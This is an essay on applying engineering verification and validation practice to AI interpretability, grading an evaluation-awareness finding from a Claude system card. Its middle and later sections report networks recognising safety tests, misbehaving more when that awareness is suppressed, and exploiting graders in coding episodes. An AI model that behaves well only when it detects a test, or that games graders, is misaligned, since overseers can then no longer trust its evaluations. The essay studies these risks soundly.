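ASTM's *Standard Practice for Finite Element Analysis* gives an idea of the accuracy to expect. At two places on a tray, the simulated stress was 6.8 percent too low and 3.1 percent too high. Suppose a simulation predicts a stress of 300 units for one size and 310 for another. If the first were 6.8 percent too low and the second 3.1 percent too high, the real stresses would be about 322 and 301, and the laboratory would test the wrong size. If the predictions were 300 and 400, the same errors would not change the choice.

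### A fixed scale for the evidence

With V&V 40, engineers write a new scale for each factor and each project. *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007) proposed a fixed scale, which makes it easier to see where a project is weak. It has six elements, each scored from 0 to 3. At level 0 engineers rely on judgement, and at level 1 they have made some informal checks. Level 2 requires some formal assessment and some outside review, and level 3 requires formal assessment throughout, with independent outsiders reviewing nearly all of it. The table includes the paper's example of a project's scores and the levels it needed.

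| Element | Question for the engineer | Score | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometry | What did we simplify or leave out? | 1 | 2 |
| Physics and materials | Do the equations come from physics or from fitting data? | 2 | 2 |
| Code verification | Could software errors be corrupting the results? | 1 | 1 |
| Solution verification | Could numerical or human errors be corrupting them? | 0 | 2 |
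| Validation | How carefully have we compared the results with experiments? | 1 | 2 |
| Uncertainty and sensitivity | Have we found the sources of uncertainty and carried them through? | 0 | 3 |

Because errors can cancel, Oberkampf and colleagues cap the validation and uncertainty scores at two levels above the lower of the two verification scores. The project above scored 0 for solution verification, so it could not score more than 2 for validation, however good its experiments were.

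The scores describe the work, not the accuracy of the answer. If a team found that the strength of its welds varies and that this strongly affects the result, its uncertainty score would rise from 0 to 1, but its prediction would be no more accurate. Oberkampf and colleagues say that users often misread a rising score as an improvement in accuracy. They also advise against averaging the elements' scores, which they compare to calculating a chain's strength by averaging the strength of its links.

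NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), known as NASA-STD-7009, grew out of reviews that followed the loss of Columbia. The current revision, 7009B, has 43 requirements. It includes a suggested matrix for deciding how strictly a project should follow them:

| Influence of the simulation | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
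| Controlling | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| Significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| Minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

Red means the project is a clear candidate for following the whole standard. Yellow means the project's managers and NASA's technical authority decide, and green means there is no pressing reason to follow it. Influence depends on what other evidence exists. A simulation is "controlling" if there are no data from the real system or a similar one and no results from another simulation.

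NASA also grades the simulation separately from any particular use of it. Five factors cover how engineers built and tested the simulation. Six more cover a set of results, including whether the proposed use is within the validated range and how sensitive the results are to the inputs. Both groups of factors use a scale from 0 to 4. A tool like Crater might score fairly well on the first group for small debris but fail on the second for a block 400 times larger.

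### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A *system card* is a report that an AI company publishes about a new network's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) was the company's first to include results from mechanistic interpretability. The finding that drew the most attention was about *evaluation awareness*, a network's ability to detect that it is being tested. A network that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every test and still misbehave in use.

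Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* summarises the experiment. Anthropic's researchers found that features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training. The same features were active when the network read a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed them, the network mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Suppressing evaluation awareness raised the misbehaviour rate on Anthropic's existing alignment tests from 0 to roughly 8 percent.

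This suggests that the network's good test results depended partly on its recognising the tests. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested the network, could not rule out that low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness". Anthropic still considered the network its most aligned so far, based on its own measures.

Another possible explanation is that a feature for suspicious content also helps a network detect scams or forged documents in ordinary use. Suppressing it might then make the network less cautious about a dubious request, whether or not it has classified the request as a test. The experiment is good evidence that these features affect behaviour, but weaker evidence that they do so by signalling a test.

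Anthropic published more detailed findings in 2026. It reports in its card for Claude Mythos 5 that the network sometimes takes reckless actions and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware they are transgressive. The network also often reasons about being graded, sometimes without putting this into words. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, gives figures from the card for training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of cheating the grader. About 24 percent showed hidden awareness of grading, including 6 percent classed as actively exploitative. The awareness affected how the network presented its work, but not the code itself. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

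The Mythos 5 figures are better evidence of how common the problem is, but the Sonnet 4.5 finding is more useful to grade here because it links an intervention inside the network to the kind of safety test a company might use to justify a release.

The release of Sonnet 4.5 did not depend mainly on this finding. Anthropic describes its interpretability tools as part of "a wide variety of evaluation tools", and the finding was a reason to trust the good test results less. Anthropic does not appear to have decided in advance what interpretability result would have blocked the release. But evaluation awareness has affected how it reports other tests. Willison quotes a passage from the Claude Haiku 4.5 card in which Anthropic withholds the full results of one set of tests because the network's outputs had often stated that it was being tested. Anthropic cited the network's large increase in capabilities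 when it decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available.

### Grading the finding

The table grades the claim that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests. It uses the maturity model's six elements, with "mechanism" in place of physics and materials. The maturity model was not designed for this kind of claim, so another reviewer could reasonably grade some rows a level higher or lower.

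| Element | Level | Evidence published | Evidence missing | What the next level would require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | 1 | Named features, followed through training | How much relevant activity the features leave out | All the main features that track testing, with some peer review |
| Mechanism | 0 | Suppressing the features changes behaviour | The steps from recognising a test to choosing an action | Part of a circuit, traced in at least one scenario |
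| Code verification | 0 | None specific to this finding | Results on a network where the answer is known | Routine software tests, and a trial on a network trained to recognise one kind of test |
| Solution verification | 0 | No estimate of numerical error | Whether another dictionary or random seed gives the same result | A repeat with a second dictionary and several strengths of suppression |
| Validation | 1 | Less talk of tests, and more misbehaviour in some cases | Any comparison with ordinary use | Predictions for new scenarios, some based on real use, with some peer review |
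| Uncertainty and sensitivity | 0 | A rate of roughly 8 percent | A range that covers the choice of scenarios and features | An interval for the increase, and a check of which choices affect it most |

A level of 0 means "insufficient evidence", as NASA labels its own lowest level, not that the result is wrong. Anthropic may have run checks that it did not publish, and an internal reviewer with the code and logs might raise several of these grades in an afternoon.

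Some of the missing evidence would be easy to produce. If 8 runs in 100 ended in misbehaviour, a 95 percent interval for the true rate would be about 4 to 15 percent. With 80 in 1,000, it would be about 6.5 to 9.8 percent. Neither interval would show how much the rate depends on the scenario, which is probably the larger uncertainty. The researchers would have to compare results across many different scenarios to estimate that, rather than run the same few more times.

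The representation row also covers whether the explanation matches the network that people will use. For geometry, engineers reach level 3 only if they simulate the product "as built", including gaps and fasteners. According to an unofficial summary by hugobowne in *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic trained an autoencoder for Mythos Preview on a snapshot from the later stages of training. If a company keeps training a network after such a snapshot, its researchers need to show that the features still mean the same thing in the released version.

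The cap on validation would matter here too. With a 0 for both kinds of verification, the finding could not rise above level 2 for validation, even if the researchers correctly predicted the effect on a hundred new scenarios. A run of correct predictions is good evidence in itself, but the same software would probably produce both the explanation and the interventions that test it, so a bug could affect both in the same way.

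### One signal among many, or the main ground for release

How much better the evidence needs to be depends on what the company wants to do with it. If staff use the finding only to decide which tests to rewrite to look more realistic, the evidence is already good enough, because a mistake would just waste some effort.

If the finding is one of several reasons for or against a release, a sensible target might be level 2 for validation and level 1 for every other element. The published evidence is one level short of that target on every element except representation. If the finding is the main ground for release, the target should be level 3 throughout, which Oberkampf and colleagues associate with high-consequence decisions based on the simulation. The published evidence is two or three levels short of that target on every element. At level 3, most validation predictions for complete systems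 should be blind, and any outsiders making them would need access to the network's internals.

Under NASA's matrix, the more successfully researchers show that a network recognises tests, the better the evidence for their own tools has to be. Before a release there are no data from the new network in ordinary use, but there are plenty from earlier versions, along with the results of behavioural tests. If the tests count as "another model" in NASA's terms, the interpretability finding has a moderate influence on the decision, and the box is yellow if a mistake would have significant consequences. But a finding that the network recognises tests suggests that the behavioural tests are less credible than they look. Without them, the decision depends more on the interpretability evidence, so its influence rises from moderate to significant and the box turns red.

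The consequence of an error also depends on whether a finding is used as a warning or as reassurance. The Sonnet 4.5 finding was a warning, and a company that delays a release because of a false warning loses time and money. If researchers suppressed the same features in a later network, saw no rise in misbehaviour and concluded that the network was safe, a missed feature could lead the company to release a dangerous network. The experiment would be the same in both cases, but under V&V 40 the second use would carry a higher risk and require more rigorous evidence.

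A company could also follow the tibial tray example and give interpretability a smaller role. Researchers could use features to pick the scenarios in which a network is most likely to be hiding something, then test its behaviour in those scenarios, with the tests better disguised. The features would guide the search, but the decision would rest on observed behaviour. This approach still depends on the network not recognising the tests, a problem that doesn't arise when a laboratory tests a tray.

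### Schemes for interpretability and machine learning

Engineers designed these scales for physical simulations, and some researchers have proposed schemes closer to interpretability. The Mechanistic Validity project, which offers a framework for evaluating claims about circuits, asks about five kinds of validity:

- *Construct*: does the claim describe something definite that a test could refute?
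- *Internal*: did the intervention show that the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour?
- *External*: does a stronger intervention have a stronger effect, and does the result hold in other networks?
- *Measurement*: is the score reliable, and is it better than a baseline?
- *Interpretive*: does the evidence support this description of the mechanism better than the alternatives?

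The last category would expose the main weakness of the Sonnet 4.5 finding, that the features might represent suspicion in general. The maturity model covers rival explanations only as one source of uncertainty, so a reviewer could easily miss this weakness. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles*, most studies of one network and one task deserve a verdict of "causally suggestive" or "mechanistically supported". The Sonnet 4.5 finding would probably be "causally suggestive", since suppressing the features had an effect but another explanation of them remains possible.

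Like Oberkampf and colleagues, the project does not combine everything into one number, and it treats a claim as only as strong as its weakest part. It also asks researchers to report disagreements between methods. In one of its own comparisons, two methods picked almost entirely different components for what was supposed to be the same circuit, and a reader who saw only one result would not have known that they disagreed.

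But the project's verdicts don't depend on the decision. A causally suggestive finding gets the same verdict whether a company uses it to rewrite a test or to release a network. Researchers could combine the two approaches by using V&V 40 to set the required rigour and the five kinds of validity to organise the evidence.

Lan and colleagues would run their continuous public review on a platform where researchers post replications, failed attempts and criticisms, and gradually turn the lessons into guidelines. Software would record which assumptions each claim depends on. For example, the claim about Sonnet 4.5 might depend on the assumption that one feature represents test awareness. If someone later showed that the feature responds equally to ordinary scams, the platform would downgrade the claim and alert people who follow it.

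A system card has no such mechanism, although a company may continue to cite its findings for years. NASA's 2024 revision contains a modest version of the idea, a requirement to track defects and problems in a simulation. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the larger proposal needs active users, which the platform doesn't yet have. The platform would also work badly for findings about closed networks, because outsiders can't repeat the experiments unless the company gives them access.

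ASME's subcommittee on machine learning, VVUQ 70, is taking a more formal approach. Kaizer, a nuclear engineer who chairs it, describes its draft framework in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*. He argues that most frameworks collect the errors that experts have met before, so they may miss new kinds of error. He starts from axioms, statements that must all be true if a model is credible, and asks whether the evidence supports each one. The framework treats physics-based simulations as a special case in which engineers have knowledge beyond what is in the data.

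It covers only models that predict physical values, which excludes a chatbot. NASA (2026) similarly says in its February handbook that its standard should work for most AI models that predict how a real system will respond, but may be less applicable to chatbots. Neither limit rules out grading an explanation of a chatbot, because the explanation predicts how a real system, the network, will respond to an intervention.

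Kaizer's method could be useful even without the framework. For the Sonnet 4.5 claim, the axioms might be that the features track recognition of a test, that suppressing them removes this recognition and little else, and that the network would behave in ordinary use as it does in tests with the features suppressed. Anthropic's experiment gives some support to the first. The second is open to the objection about suspicion, and the third needs evidence from outside the tests. A reader can see what is wrong with the claim faster from this short list than from the six-row table, but can't tell from the list whether the software works.

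### Whether scoring tables reward paperwork

Many engineers dislike maturity scores because a team can raise them by writing documents. NASA's guidance on an earlier version of its standard gives this objection some support. In it, NASA notes that every requirement in one group begins with "Shall document" and that none calls for any other activity. A team could therefore meet those requirements by documenting that it had done nothing.

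Such a statement has some value, because a manager who reads "nobody has tested this tool on debris of this size" knows more than one who hears only the tool's name. NASA's newer handbook adds that its documentation requirements are meant to provide evidence that work took place, and that a team can cite existing records instead of writing a new document. Under the current grading scale, a team that admits it did nothing would also comply with the reporting rule but would still score 0.

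The same handbook defends checklists by citing a study in which surgical teams that used them had fewer deaths and complications. The study only partly supports using maturity tables, because a surgical checklist prompts a team to act at the right moment, for example to check a patient's identity before an operation. A maturity table is often filled in after the work is over, when the main temptation is to describe the work generously. It would be more like a surgical checklist if researchers set the target levels before they began.

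A stronger complaint is that the levels are vague. *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network* (Lin and Dinh, 2020) argues that the maturity model's verbal descriptions can be obscure and lead to inconsistent scores. It replaces the descriptions with probabilities, so that each piece of evidence changes the estimated chance that a simulation is adequate. This makes the reasoning easier to check, but experts still have to supply many of the probabilities, and the paper acknowledges criticism that its way of combining adequacy with the simulation's predictions is arbitrary. In interpretability, such probabilities would be mostly guesswork, because nobody knows how often a finding at a given level turns out to be right.

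Averaging the scores makes the problem worse. The Sonnet 4.5 finding scores 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0, which averages 0.33. If the researchers documented every relevant feature and raised the first score to 3, the average would double to 0.67, even though nobody had tested the software or repeated the analysis. If managers insist on a summary, Oberkampf and colleagues recommend giving the minimum, average and maximum together. Here the minimum would stay at 0, so managers would at least have a reason to ask why.

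Researchers can also make the levels harder to claim without good evidence. Two reviewers could grade a finding separately and publish both sets of scores, which would show how vague the level descriptions are. A higher level could require a test that the explanation might have failed, such as a prediction registered before the intervention. Each score could also appear next to the result behind it. A decision-maker learns very little from "Validation: level 1" without also knowing that misbehaviour rose from 0 to roughly 8 percent, and only in test scenarios. Sandia's *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)* similarly describes the model as a communication tool that must include a discussion of the supporting evidence.

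Without a table, readers have to find the gaps in a system card themselves. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a review of one of Anthropic's later cards, puts the card's length at more than 200 pages. In a document that long, it is easy to miss that nobody ran a particular check, such as repeating an analysis with a second dictionary, whereas a six-row table shows the omission as a 0.

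## Where the comparison with engineering simulation fails

Interpretability researchers can repeat an experiment more exactly than engineers can. They can copy a network exactly, run the copy twice on the same text, then change one number inside it and run it again. An engineer can't tear the same steel plate twice, and the ten plates at Sandia's main laboratory differed enough to crack along two routes. But interpretability researchers are worse off in several other respects, because much of V&V depends on things that engineers can take for granted, starting with the laws of physics.

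### Exact access and its limits

ASME's formula for validation uncertainty includes a term, u_D, for measurement error. For one network and one prompt, this term is close to zero because there is no sensor to calibrate and no variation between specimens, though rounding on different processors may change the last digits of an activation. An average over prompts still has sampling error unless the researcher can run every possible input, as with clock addition.

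Interventions on a model are also exact. A researcher can change one attention head's activity without changing any weights, whereas an engineer who wanted to find out how much the wall's springiness matters would have to build another wall, which would probably differ in other ways too. Exactness doesn't make the result easy to interpret, though. The name-completion circuit's score depended heavily on the kind of ablation, even though the software performed each one exactly.

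Only people with a network's weights can examine its internals directly. Outsiders who can study a commercial chatbot only through its replies know less about its internals than an engineer knows about those of a wing.

### Proofs that cover every input

Researchers can also prove things about a network, because it consists of arithmetic and a theorem about that arithmetic applies to the network itself. Engineers can't do this for a physical object. For example, a real beam is never perfectly uniform, so no theorem about the bending equation guarantees how far its tip will move.

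In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 tiny networks to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one layer with one attention head and no MLP, about 8,300 parameters in total. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller. If the input is 5, 10, 20 and 21, the head gives 21 about 77 percent of its attention and 20 nearly all the rest, so the network outputs 21.

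The researchers used this explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy. The longest proof doesn't use the explanation and runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. Shorter proofs use the explanation to group many inputs together, and count a group as correct only if the network would get its worst case right. For anything the explanation doesn't cover, the proof assumes whatever would reduce the network's accuracy the most, which Gross and colleagues call *pessimal ablation*. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

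| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the network into three paths and check them on simplified inputs | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic trick | About 2 million | 34.9% |

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to grade an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, because a faithful explanation leads to a higher guarantee and a shorter proof. But the last two rows of the table use the same explanation, and a better way of adding up worst cases doubles the guarantee. A low guarantee may therefore come from a clumsy proof rather than an inaccurate explanation, as may have happened with the coset account of the shuffle networks.

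Researchers can't run every input through a language network, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. They would need short proofs instead, and these were a problem even for the tiny networks. When Gross and colleagues replaced each matrix behind the attention scores with a simple approximation, each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. For example, ten steps that each add an error of up to 10 percent could make a result 159 percent too high if all the errors were upward, while independent errors of that size would typically leave it off by about 32 percent. The team suspects that there is often no short explanation of why such errors fail to build up.

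The usual search for a circuit compares it with the network on sample inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) presents a way to prove that the two agree on every image close to the samples, where any pixel may change by up to a small amount. The method joins the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then runs a *verifier* on it, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on what a network can output. The search tries removing one component at a time, and leaves it out only if the verifier can certify that the circuit's output stays close to the network's.

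| Images | Parts in the network | Parts in the circuit, samples only | Share of those circuits that hold for all nearby images | Parts in the certified circuit | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Road signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
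| Runways | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits hold for all nearby images by construction. Most of the circuits checked only on samples fail on some nearby image, although they matched the network on every sample and are only slightly smaller. Each circuit had only three sample images, so this shows the risk of validating on very few inputs rather than a problem with sampling in general. The guarantee also becomes less useful as it widens, because the circuits grow. For the digits, allowing pixels to change by 0.05 instead of 0.01 raised the average certified circuit from 15.8 to 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons, and a circuit that includes nearly the whole network explains very little.

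The digit network has 10,479 parameters and the road-sign network about 270,000, while widely used language models have billions. Hadad and colleagues expect verifiers to improve but acknowledge that verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art networks.

### Explanations without laws

Interpretability has no counterpart to the physical laws that let engineers extend results from small foam tests to a large block. A network has exact equations, but they describe the computation it performs, so running them on a new prompt tests the network again rather than extrapolating from the explanation. If the explanation is that "these heads copy the name that appears once", researchers have no law from which to predict whether the heads still do so in a 40-page contract. Some constraints hold on every prompt. In most language networks a head can't read later text, and a one-layer network can't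 form induction heads. These constraints rule out some mechanisms, but they don't show which of the others a network will use on an untested prompt.

This makes interpretability less like engineering simulation than like some social science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), the philosopher Eric Winsberg describes simulation as "downward" because it starts from an accepted theory, which helps justify its results. The philosopher Wendy Parker objects that many simulations in the social sciences have no such theory. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, squares of two colours on a chessboard represent two groups of people who prefer neighbours from their own group. Mild and strong preferences both produce a fully segregated board. Matching the model to a segregated city would therefore not show how strong people's preferences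 are, or what would happen if those preferences weakened.

The engineering practice that suffers most is prediction outside the validation domain. Interpretability researchers have little choice but to test the new conditions directly.

### No single answer to converge to

Refining a simulation's grid can bring its results closer to an exact solution, but a sparse dictionary has no exact solution to approach as researchers refine it. A toy example from Hadad and colleagues shows that circuits can also lack an exact solution, even without a dictionary and with a perfect test.

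Their network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six parts. Its output is the XOR of the parts, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Part v₁ copies x₂, v₂ and v₃ both copy x₁, v₄ and v₅ both calculate x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x₂.

| Parts kept | Output | Matches the network? |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ | Yes |
| v₁, v₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ | No |
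| v₁, v₂, v₃ | x₂ | Yes |
| v₂, v₄ | x₂ | Yes |

Adding v₂ to a perfect circuit breaks it, and then adding v₃ repairs it. A circuit's error therefore doesn't always fall steadily as the circuit grows, and a researcher who plots error against size may mistake a temporary dip for convergence. The circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} have no parts in common, and neither contains an unnecessary part. Both are correct on all four possible inputs, so more data can't show which is the true circuit.

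Hadad and colleagues prove that a stricter test can solve the first problem. The circuit must also match the network no matter which activity from a permitted range replaces that of the missing parts. If that range meets certain conditions, adding parts to a passing circuit never makes it fail. A search can still stop at a circuit that isn't the smallest. Solution verification therefore can't establish that a search has found *the* circuit, though it remains useful for sample sizes and integrals, where there is a definite quantity to approach.

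### Parts that do not come apart

Engineers validate parts of a missile before the whole because they expect the parts to behave much the same once assembled. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small don't fit that expectation, because they take over copying names only when the main heads fail. Gross and colleagues' proofs also suggest that uncertainty would be hard to carry from one level of testing to the next, since worst-case error bounds became useless within a single layer with one head.

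Engineers also have trouble with strong interactions. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a common method in which a detailed simulation of a small region passes a few summary numbers to a coarser simulation of the whole. This fails when the two scales strongly affect each other, so engineers then run both simulations at once. Interpretability researchers do something comparable when they replace a neuron's activity with the activity its description predicts, while the rest of the network keeps running. This tests whether the description works in context, but researchers lose the main advantage of a validation hierarchy, which lets engineers test a part once and rely on the result in many assemblies.

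### Findings that expire

Companies often retrain a network after researchers have studied it, and a correct finding can then become false with no obvious change in behaviour. This happened during the training of a small Pythia network, when other attention heads replaced a name mover, a head that copies a name to the output.

Engineers have to recheck a simulation when a design changes, but much of their earlier evidence still applies because a redesigned wing obeys the same physics as the old one. Interpretability researchers rarely know how much of their evidence still applies after retraining, so it is harder for them to build up credibility across versions of a model as engineers do across versions of a product.

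Compact proofs suggest a partial remedy. Each one combines a theorem that covers every network of the same design with a calculation on one network's weights. After retraining, the theorem still holds, so researchers need to repeat only the calculation. If the network no longer uses the mechanism the proof relies on, the guarantee should weaken, which would alert them to the change. Gross and colleagues reused their proof strategies on all 151 networks and tested the approach on another 604 trained for inputs of various lengths. For findings without a proof, researchers could rerun the original prompts and interventions on every new version of the network.

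### Networks that recognise the test

A neural network can behave differently when it is being tested, whereas being in a laboratory does not change how a wing bends under a given load. The closest engineering precedent is probably Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Measurements on the road revealed the higher emissions. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software, but a network can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

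Anthropic's findings on its recent networks suggest that the ability to recognise tests is now well established, although the effects on behaviour vary and are sometimes modest. Even a moderate effect could make a test result badly misleading. Suppose a network recognises 90 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 8 percent of the rest. The measured rate of misbehaviour will be 0.8 percent. If the network never suspects a test in ordinary use, the real rate will be 8 percent, ten times the measured rate. Running more tests would only narrow the error bars around 0.8 percent.

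A network's ability to detect testing weakens validation itself, because engineers assume that a test piece responds to the conditions they set and not to being tested. This mostly affects claims about what a network will do when nobody is checking. There is no evidence that GPT-2 small completes names differently when researchers are testing it. Researchers can also replay real conversations or suppress the features that represent being tested, which Volkswagen's emissions examiners had no equivalent for. But suppression works only if researchers have identified the right features, and their explanation of what those features do also needs validation.

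### Whether anyone can validate a model

Some critics think V&V is oversold even in engineering simulation. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argue that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. They had in mind cases such as the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where a model's prediction of groundwater flow could support a decision with consequences lasting a very long time.

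Oreskes and colleagues give several reasons. Natural systems are open, so their behaviour depends on conditions that the model leaves out or that nobody has measured. Different models can produce the same output, and two wrong assumptions can cancel out. Inferring that a model is true because its prediction came true is a logical fallacy. If someone says, "If it rains, I'll stay at home", finding them at home doesn't prove that it is raining. Oreskes and colleagues therefore prefer to say that evidence *confirms* a model to some degree, and that the model becomes more probable as its successes grow in number and variety.

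They are also sceptical of holding back data for testing. Modellers tune a model on half of their data and test it on the other half, but the test usually goes badly, so they tune the model again and the second half becomes part of the calibration.

Engineers reply that "verification" and "validation" are technical terms that refer to a given accuracy over a given range of uses, not to absolute truth. This is a good answer to the argument about truth, because engineers now define validation as measuring the *degree* of agreement for an intended use, so it is partial by definition. But Oreskes and colleagues also quote looser official definitions, such as one from the US Department of Energy, which defined validation as showing that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". A minister or company director who hears "validated" may still understand it that way, which is a reason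 to state the intended use and the error every time.

The criticism that models of natural systems can't be verified applies only partly to neural networks. Oreskes and colleagues suggest, without giving details, that many artificial intelligence models can't be verified either, but they accept that people can prove things about purely formal systems. A fixed network with a fixed list of inputs is such a system. In use, it becomes part of an open system, because nobody can list what people will type or which documents and tools they will connect. Oreskes and colleagues also say that complete access to a natural system would remove the need for models. This doesn't seem to hold for networks, since researchers can record every activation and still need an explanation. Complete access also doesn't solve the more serious problem for interpretability, which is that several models can fit the same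 evidence.

### Whether verification and validation are separate

Winsberg argues that engineers often cannot verify a complex simulation before validating it, because they can rarely show mathematically that the computed answer is close to the exact solution. They gain confidence by combining theory, numerical checks, physical intuition and agreement with data, so that "simulation results are sanctioned all at once". The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that modellers sometimes choose equations partly because errors in the equations offset numerical errors. In such cases, it is hard to say what separate verification would mean.

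*Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism*, by Jebeile and Ardourel, reviews the replies to Winsberg. Margaret Morrison, a philosopher of science, thinks he overlooks well-developed techniques such as manufactured solutions. Jebeile and Ardourel point to formal methods, which use logic to prove properties of software without comparing it with experiments. One program based on these methods proved that the Airbus A340's main flight-control software, 132,000 lines of code, was free of a whole class of errors. Another checked the mesh of a storm-surge simulation. In a 2017 survey of 283 people who work with simulations, 21.2 percent used formal methods for verification and 35.8 percent used systematic trial and error.

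These examples answer only part of the objection. A proof that a mesh is well formed does not show that the calculated surge is close to the exact solution. Jebeile and Ardourel accept that Winsberg is right about many models and that whether he is right depends on the field. Some engineers also suggest leaving verified code unchanged during validation and simulating the same system with two or more models.

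Winsberg's objection that verification and validation can't be cleanly separated is stronger in interpretability than in most engineering. A sparse dictionary is both a numerical approximation and a list of the concepts in the explanation, and researchers may choose its size because the features look sensible. Verification and validation are therefore mixed from the start. Researchers can still partly separate them by testing the software on planted circuits before using it, then fixing the dictionary before collecting validation data.

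### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

A large simulation takes far more steps than anyone could check. Philosophers call such a process *epistemically opaque*, and the same is true of a large network. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that people can still be justified in believing the results if the process reliably gives trustworthy ones. A coffee machine that has made good espresso for months gives us reason to expect another good cup, even if we have never looked inside. They call this view *computational reliabilism* and name four sources of evidence for reliability:

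- verification and validation
- agreement between models with different structures
- a record of past successes and failures
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own

Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy are an example of agreement, where one follows individual people and the other follows populations connected by travel. Interpretability researchers could similarly check whether analyzing neurons and analyzing dictionary features lead to the same conclusion.

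Durán and Formanek require each source to be reliable, but admit they can't say where the chain of sources ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a more practical objection from John Symons and Jack Horner, that software errors are not spread randomly, so a good record on a sample of cases may reveal little about untested cases. Symons's frequent co-author Ramón Alvarado adds that people who rely on a tool need to know how it fails, not just how often.

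Both objections matter for networks. A long record of good behaviour is poor evidence if the network can detect which cases count towards the record. Reliabilism may suit interpretability tools better than the networks themselves. A researcher could trust a feature-finding method that had repeatedly exposed hidden faults in blind tests, even without a theory of why it works. The record of such methods is short and mixed so far, and most of it comes from tests on planted behaviours.

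### What interpretability is for

What researchers should validate depends on what they want from an explanation, and they disagree about that. Neel Nanda, who worked on clock addition, takes the pragmatic view that researchers should study real networks and judge progress by measurable results, even if their understanding remains partial. Leo Gao, who worked on weight-sparse networks at OpenAI, has the more ambitious aim of finding circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. He is betting that deeper understanding will still hold when networks change.

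A pragmatist would validate the tool in its intended use. If staff use a deception probe to choose which transcripts to read, the pragmatist would test whether they catch more lies with it than with a simpler method, such as asking the network whether it was truthful. It doesn't matter much whether the probe's direction "really" represents deception. This approach is close to how engineers think under V&V 40, and it makes rival explanations less troubling. However, success in one setting gives little reason to expect success in another.

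Gao's aim requires validating the mechanism itself, so agreement between a circuit and the network's output is only a start. Researchers also have to test each described step, look for parts they missed, and account for what remains unexplained. Causal scrubbing and compact proofs are suitable tests because they penalise gaps in an explanation. An explanation could fail these tests and still be good enough for choosing transcripts.

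A position between the two is to treat interpretability as debugging. Researchers would find the cause of a fault, change it, and certify that, over a limited set of inputs, the fault is gone and nothing else has broken. Their explanation need not be unique, but they have to validate the repair's side effects as carefully as the repair itself.

Other researchers doubt that large networks have mechanisms simple enough for people to understand. The unexplained errors in Gross and colleagues' tiny networks give this doubt some support, although failing to find a short proof doesn't show that none exists. On this view, people should treat the network as a black box and validate its behaviour directly, or look only for broad patterns in its activity. The main difficulty with this view is evaluation awareness, which makes behaviour in tests less trustworthy.

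To help choose between these aims, researchers could build a simple probe and a detailed circuit for the same behaviour in one network, record what each predicts, then retrain the network and check the predictions again. If the circuit's predictions stayed accurate for much longer, even a pragmatist should see value in the extra work of finding it. If both failed equally quickly, it would be hard to justify that work on the grounds that deeper explanations outlast changes to the network.
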